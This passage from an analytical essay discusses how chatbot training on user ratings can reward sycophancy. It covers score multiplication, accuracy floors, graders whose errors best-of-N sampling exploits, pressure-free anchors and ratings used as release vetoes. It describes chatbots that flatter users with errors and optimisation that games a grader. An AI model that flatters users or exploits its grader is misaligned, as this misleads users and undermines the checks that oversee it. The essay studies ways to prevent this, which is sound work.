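Sun and colleagues multiplied their scores instead of adding them. Each query suggested by their shopping assistant gets separate scores for whether the assistant can answer it, whether it is factually sound and whether it adds anything to the conversation. If any score is zero, the product is zero. But multiplication effectively enforces a minimum only against very low scores. In the example above, A would still win, with 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 against 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

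After the full training, every suggestion passed all three checks for 86.1% of test queries, up from 36.7% for the original model. In a live test, orders rose by 8.47% compared with another model trained by reinforcement learning. This shows that improving quality can go together with commercial success, but the researchers did not compare the model with one rewarded for clicks, so the test doesn't show whether giving up clicks as a reward helps or hurts.

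A floor can apply to every answer or only to the average. An average floor is easier to train with, because engineers can turn it into a penalty and raise it until the average is high enough. However, a chatbot can meet an average floor of 0.75 by scoring 0.8 on 90% of prompts and 0.3 on the rest. If the rest come from vulnerable users, the floor doesn't protect them. Shapira and colleagues state their requirement both per prompt and on average, but they consider a separate penalty for every prompt too computationally demanding at scale.

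Even a floor on each answer is only as good as the grader that enforces it. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user with an error and 70% are correct, and that the grader wrongly passes one flattering answer in ten. With best-of-N sampling, the most liked answer that passes will be a flattering one whenever at least one gets through. The probability of this is 1 − 0.97^N, which is 3% for one answer, 11% for four and 39% for 16. Stronger selection for liking therefore finds the grader's mistakes more often. (The calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent of each other. If it always misses the same kind of error, more samples won't make that error harder to find, but they won't be needed either.)

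### Accuracy without an answer key

To supply the accuracy score, a company can run tests on code and check many factual answers against sources. Medical and legal answers need experts. It would be too expensive to have them grade every answer, but they can grade a random sample to show how often an automatic grader is wrong. Sun and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human annotators on 500 suggestions and found 90.4% agreement. On open-ended complaints from real users, an automatic check agreed with annotators much less, so a company can't assume that a grader tested on product queries will work on personal advice.

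Personal advice may have no correct answer to compare against, but parts of a response can still be checked, such as whether it invents facts about an absent partner, leaves out a known risk or claims certainty about someone's motives. A company could set minimum standards for these and let user ratings decide among the responses that meet them. This would not determine who was right in a quarrel, but it would stop user approval from rewarding the most obvious faults.

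Another substitute is to compare the chatbot's answer with one it gave without pressure. Mohsin and colleagues describe these pressure-free answers as anchors, not as the truth, so their method can also cover matters of opinion. However, an anchor keeps any flaws in the original answer. If a chatbot states a medical myth without pressure, consistency training will teach it to repeat the myth to everyone.

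The choice of grader also determines whose standards the model is trained to meet. If a company replaces users' approval with a written list of criteria, the people who write the list gain the influence that users had. They may know more about medicine than the average user but less about what a particular user needs.

### Ratings as a warning

A company can use ratings to find faults instead of training on them. When thumbs-downs increase for tax questions, for example, engineers can read the conversations, find the cause and correct it with data they have checked. The chatbot then doesn't learn to seek high ratings. Engineers can also use the details in complaints about what went wrong, which a reward model would reduce to a number.

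The same users still decide whether to rate, so engineers may investigate the wrong topics. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, the raw share of positive ratings was 30 to 70 percentage points too low in topics where dissatisfied users were much more eager to respond. Their system flags a topic only when its estimated quality is below a target, such as 70%, and the estimate is precise enough. A misleading rating then wastes some of an engineer's time, which is much less harmful than a misleading reward.

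Developers can also use ratings to block a release, as Han and colleagues suggest. They recommend combining their model for predicting heart reactions with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, since on its own it would mostly measure positive tone.

A veto still selects for approval, though more weakly. If a company blocks every version that gets fewer hearts than the current one, it will block a version that gets fewer hearts because it flatters less, and approval can't fall between releases. The company could reduce this pressure by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version and allowing a moderate drop in hearts. It could also count only ratings tied to an identifiable complaint, such as a wrong answer, so that it doesn't block a version for complimenting users less.

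### What the corrections cost in approval

How much approval a company loses by correcting the reward signal depends partly on when it measures. Hindsight training did not measurably lower ratings straight after the chat, and it raised them by about a point on a five-point scale once people knew the outcome. This result comes from one shopping experiment with prepared answers, but it is the most direct evidence that a correction can make up for any approval it loses.

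Training a chatbot to agree less would probably lower its approval from users. A neutral reply to a personal dispute should lose less approval than a disapproving one, but when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, most chose the sycophantic one. If competitors offer more agreeable chatbots, some users may leave before they notice any benefit from a franker one.

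The approval lost to an accuracy floor depends on how often the best-liked answer fails it. Choosing B over A in the example gives up 0.4 points of liking, so if one prompt in 20 presents such a choice, the average loss is 0.02 points. Most of the loss would come in conversations where users are mistaken and sure of themselves, so some customers would be very annoyed even though the average loss is small.

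Weighting feedback can make a company's figures look worse even when it works. If it shifts the chatbot towards the preferences of people who seldom rate, frequent raters may be less satisfied while the improvement for everyone else goes unrecorded. Bridging has a similar drawback, since it gives up strong approval from one side to get moderate approval from both.

Keeping ratings out of training means giving up gains in approval such as Meta's increase in hearts. To find out what such gains are worth, a company would have to run its A/B tests long enough to measure return visits, and ask some of the users who left why they did.
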